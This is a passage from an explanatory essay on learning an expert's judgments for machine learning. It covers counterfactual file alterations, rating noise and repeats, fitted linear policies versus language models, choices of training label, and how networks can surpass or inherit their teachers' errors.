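The most informative case may be one that no expert can take seriously. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, made this trade-off explicit. They wanted software to learn what a user considers good or unsafe, for example in a car-racing game, without having to do anything unsafe first. Their program invented sequences of behaviour and asked for labels. It chose each sequence to maximise

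informativeness + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

When λ is zero, the program ignores realism and may produce sequences that a user can't understand. When λ is high, it produces only ordinary behaviour and learns little from it. They used four measures of informativeness. For the invented doctor, these would favour files on which several fitted models disagree, files with the highest predicted urgency, those with the lowest, and files unlike any the doctor has rated.

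In a simple navigation task, the program learned to recognise every unsafe state, while the comparison methods recognised none. But the users were simulated, and simulated users answer absurd questions as reliably as sensible ones, so the experiments can't show how large λ should be when people answer.

More recent work builds plausibility into the alteration. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, altered photographs of birds by minimising the sum of four terms: the distance from the original, the error in reaching the target class, the number of pixels changed, and a penalty for images unlike real members of that class. They labelled each altered photograph with its target class, without asking any person. A network trained on these photographs classified 76% of its worst group correctly, compared with 65% after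 ordinary training and 57% to 63% after training on alterations made without the plausibility penalty. Those alterations also had no limit on the number of pixels changed, so plausibility may not account for the whole difference.

Since this gain required no human labels, anyone planning to pay experts should first measure how much of the improvement machine-made labels can provide.

Screening also seems to help with text. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports on models that identify what a reviewer thinks of each aspect of a product or service. Training on altered reviews that had passed validation raised accuracy on altered test pairs from 62.8 to 74.6. Cruder alterations based on a word list raised it only to 64.1, and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) compared alterations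 written by language models with alterations written by people, in several languages. The language models' alterations made the models trained on them more robust in some set-ups and less robust in others.

For patient files, the developer can ask a second doctor to remove impossible cases, and let the doctors rating the files answer "this couldn't happen". The developer also needs to check details related to the one changed. For example, if a patient collapsed while dropping her daughter at nursery, changing her age from 45 to 70 makes the story odd. Changing the story too fixes that, but the new rating then reflects both changes, so the developer should record each one.

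### Why one before-and-after pair is not enough

Suppose the invented doctor rates a file, a developer changes the patient's age from 45 to 70, and the doctor rates the new version some days later. The older age adds 8 points to the doctor's average rating. But each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10.7, so the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of

10.7 × √2 = 15.1

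The true change is 8/15.1, or 0.53, standard deviations above zero, so in about 30% of such pairs the doctor will give the older patient the lower rating. The developer will then conclude that age makes the case less urgent.

A policy fitted to 32 ratings of the 16 combinations is much more reliable. Its estimate of the age effect is 8 points with a standard error of 3.8, so the estimate would have the wrong direction only about 2% of the time.

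| Change | Effect on the doctor's average rating | One pair points the wrong way | Fitted policy points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing pain to pressing pain | 30 points | 2% | Almost never |
| Normal ECG to abnormal ECG | 20 points | 9% | Almost never |
| Age 45 to age 70 | 8 points | 30% | 2% |
| Non-smoker to smoker | 2 points | 45% | 30% |

The policy estimates each effect more precisely because it uses all 32 ratings for each one. Sixteen before-and-after pairs that change age would estimate the effect of age just as precisely. But if every pair started from the same file, the doctor would have to give another 32 ratings for each of the other cues.

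These figures assume that the doctor adds up the cues. If the older age adds 16 points when the ECG is abnormal and nothing when it is normal, a weighted sum without an age × ECG column will estimate the effect as 8 points in both situations, however many ratings the doctor gives.

The figures also assume that the errors in different ratings are independent. If the doctor rates all the original files on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, and happens to rate every file 5 points lower on Friday, the age effect will look like 3 points instead of 8. Mixing original and altered files in every session prevents this.

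Showing both versions side by side makes the errors similar, so that they partly cancel. If the two errors correlate at *r*, the standard deviation of the difference is

10.7 × √(2 × (1 − r))

At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 10.7 and 23% of pairs point the wrong way. At 0.8, it falls to 6.8 and 12% of pairs point the wrong way.

The disadvantage of side-by-side pairs is that the doctor can see exactly what has changed, and may report a belief about age instead of judging the patient. This doctor gave age 20 of 100 importance points, which corresponds to 12 points on the urgency scale. Side-by-side pairs might therefore consistently give an age effect close to 12 points, even though the doctor adds only 8 when seeing the files separately. A developer can test for this by presenting most files separately and a few as pairs, then comparing the two estimates of the age effect.

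### Repeats and several experts

Some files should appear twice so that the developer can measure the random error. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), one of the kidney studies, repeated some of its cases in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. But people drop out of long studies. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. With only a few busy doctors, two sessions, one week apart, are more realistic.

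The developer should also ask several doctors to rate the cases, and store each rating with the doctor's name, the date and the version of the file. The developer can wait to average the ratings until it is clear whether the doctors differ at random or follow different rules. If they follow different rules, the hospital has to decide which rule it wants.

### Linear weights and language models

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) compared a weighted sum with a language model that can read an expert's answers and explanations. They asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between hypothetical results of a national policy for allocating donor hearts. Six figures described each result, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and the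 transplant rate for disadvantaged patients.

In earlier studies of organ allocation, people chose which of two patients should get the organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this approach confuses means with ends, because people may know what they want a transplant system to achieve without knowing which rule would achieve it.

Their program used the earlier answers to choose each question. It tracked every set of weights that still fitted those answers and picked a comparison that would rule out many of them. People needed about 40 questions on average. In simulations, 250 randomly chosen questions did not reach the same precision. Adaptive questioning can be fragile, though, since one careless answer may rule out the true weights. A rival method was about as quick when the simulated answers were noise-free, but had much larger errors when they were noisy.

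Each person then answered ten new questions. The fitted weights predicted 76% of these answers, and most of the mistakes were on near-ties. For the thirteen people who had also explained their choices in writing, the fitted weights were right 82% of the time. Language models given the same people's answers and explanations were right at most 73% of the time, or 79% when also given the fitted weights.

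The difference between 82% and 79% is four answers out of 130, too small to show that the weighted sum is better. But the results gave no sign that the language models got anything from the explanations beyond what the weights already captured. The questions suited a weighted sum because each option was a table of six numbers. A language model might be more useful when the cases are long patient files.

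Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation based on 2019 data, the policy achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current American policy. This doesn't show that people would prefer the new policy, because it was trained and scored using the same fitted weights. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life reached 92%, so the elicited weights accounted for little of the improvement.

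### What to train on

Once the ratings are in, the developer can train the network to predict the raw ratings, averages of repeated ratings, the fitted policy's predictions, or the output of a rule that the expert has written down. The table shows how far each typically is from the invented doctor's own average rating of a case.

| Training target | If the doctor adds up the cues | If the doctor also follows a pattern that the sum misses |
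|---|---|---|
| One raw rating | 10.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Average of two ratings | 7.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Policy fitted to 32 ratings | 4.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Rule based on the doctor's stated weights | 8.1 points | 11.6 points |

The last column assumes that the weighted sum explains 75% of the variance in the ratings and that repeated ratings correlate at 0.90. The fitted policy is the best target in the middle column, but here it is worse than a single raw rating, so the developer should look at the repeated ratings before choosing a target.

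**Raw ratings** are best when there are many of them and the network is given more than the researcher's list of cues, for example the whole ECG tracing. The network can learn patterns that nobody thought to put in a formula, and training on many similar cases averages out much of the random error. If the model is a weighted sum, training on 32 raw ratings gives exactly the same weights as training on the 16 averages.

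**Averaged ratings** are best when each case's label has to be right. This matters most for test cases, because random errors in the test labels make every model look worse than it is. Averaging across doctors also reduces the influence of any one doctor's habits, which helps if the hospital wants the group's policy rather than one doctor's.

**The fitted policy's predictions** are the best labels to use when ratings are scarce, a short list of cues describes the cases fully, and the policy has predicted new ratings about as well as the doctor's consistency allows. The policy can also label thousands of altered files without more ratings from the doctor. But those labels contain no new information about the doctor, and a network trained on them will miss whatever the policy misses.

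**A written rule** is best for situations too rare to appear in the ratings, such as signs of a torn aorta, and for requirements the hospital must be able to defend. In those cases it can override labels from any other source. It is a poor choice for ordinary weighing of cues, because experts' stated weights can be inaccurate and their criteria incomplete.

### Networks that surpass their teachers

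A network trained on people's answers can become more accurate than any of those people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and another on games between players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500.

A chess model of this kind gives every possible move a probability, based on how often people played it in similar positions. If the model picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it reproduces people's blunders. At a low *temperature*, a setting that controls this randomness, it nearly always picks the most probable move. This works like a vote among the players, so a blunder that only a few of them would make rarely gets picked. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that copies the probabilities exactly can't beat its best teacher on average, if the teachers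 contribute equally on every kind of input. Their models surpassed the players only at low temperatures.

This setting is unnecessary for numerical ratings. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average rating for similar cases, so it removes random error for the same reason that Goldberg's models of clinicians did.

The improvement depends on the teachers making different mistakes. A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in their moves and suggest this as the reason. Stronger players may share more of their errors than weak players, whose errors are scattered.

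*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this condition with invented facts and simulated experts. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, and a language model trained on their statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Only about 20 experts gave the correct answer to a question, but the others' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

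When doctors choose between only two answers, such as "urgent" and "can wait", those who are wrong all give the same answer, so a vote helps only if most doctors are right. Suppose five doctors judge independently. If each is right 80% of the time on ordinary cases, their majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time on some unusual kind of case, the majority is right 16% of the time. A network that learns the majority answer will be more accurate than each doctor on ordinary cases and less accurate on the unusual ones.

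Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to surpass individual experts, which works even when non-experts share a misconception. If people comment mostly on what they know, the training data for each topic come mainly from those who understand it. A hospital can arrange this by sending difficult ECGs to heart specialists and letting doctors skip cases outside their field. Asking all the doctors to label everything would add more labels that reflect the shared misconception.

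The network must also be unable, or at least unlikely, to memorise individual labels. The models in *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) reproduced the label they had learned for more than 97% of questions, so they could hardly be more accurate than their labels. Random errors are easier to overcome when many examples follow the same pattern. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) describes an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues in which image classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy after the researchers added 100 randomly labelled examples for each original one. The same paper warns that networks can learn errors that depend consistently on the input.

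### Errors that fitting can't remove

If every doctor underestimates the likelihood of heart attacks in young women, a network trained on their ratings will too, just as a model of a judge keeps the judge's systematic mistakes. Training also cannot supply facts missing from the case files, or correct for doctors who judge described patients differently from real ones.

A network can match its labels closely and still make such errors. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) trained small networks to predict where people in pictures are looking. Against human annotations, networks trained on another model's labels had errors of about 0.26, even after the researchers had corrected some of those labels, while a network trained on human annotations had an error of 0.21. But the networks trained on the other model's labels looked better when each network was compared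 with the kind of labels it had learned from, because their error against those labels was only about 0.17. Across ten sets of labels, the error in the labels was a good predictor of how the trained networks would rank. A developer can therefore use a small trusted sample to compare sets of labels before training anything.

Bender and colleagues' measure of progress can't detect a teacher's errors either. They count how often the teacher agrees that an altered image has really changed class, which shows how closely the network matches the teacher. If the teacher is wrong about what distinguishes the classes, the measure will improve as the network learns the same mistake.

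Only real patients with known outcomes can reveal a teacher's mistakes. The most useful are the few who break the pattern in the records, such as young patients whose ECG was abnormal and who later had a scan. A developer should hold some of these patients back from training, even if it is tempting to use them all. In most of their experiments, Delzer and Bender had only two images from the smallest group in the data for choosing between versions of a network, and they found the choice unreliable. Even with 50 such patients, if the network were right about 80% of them, the standard error would be nearly 6 percentage points.
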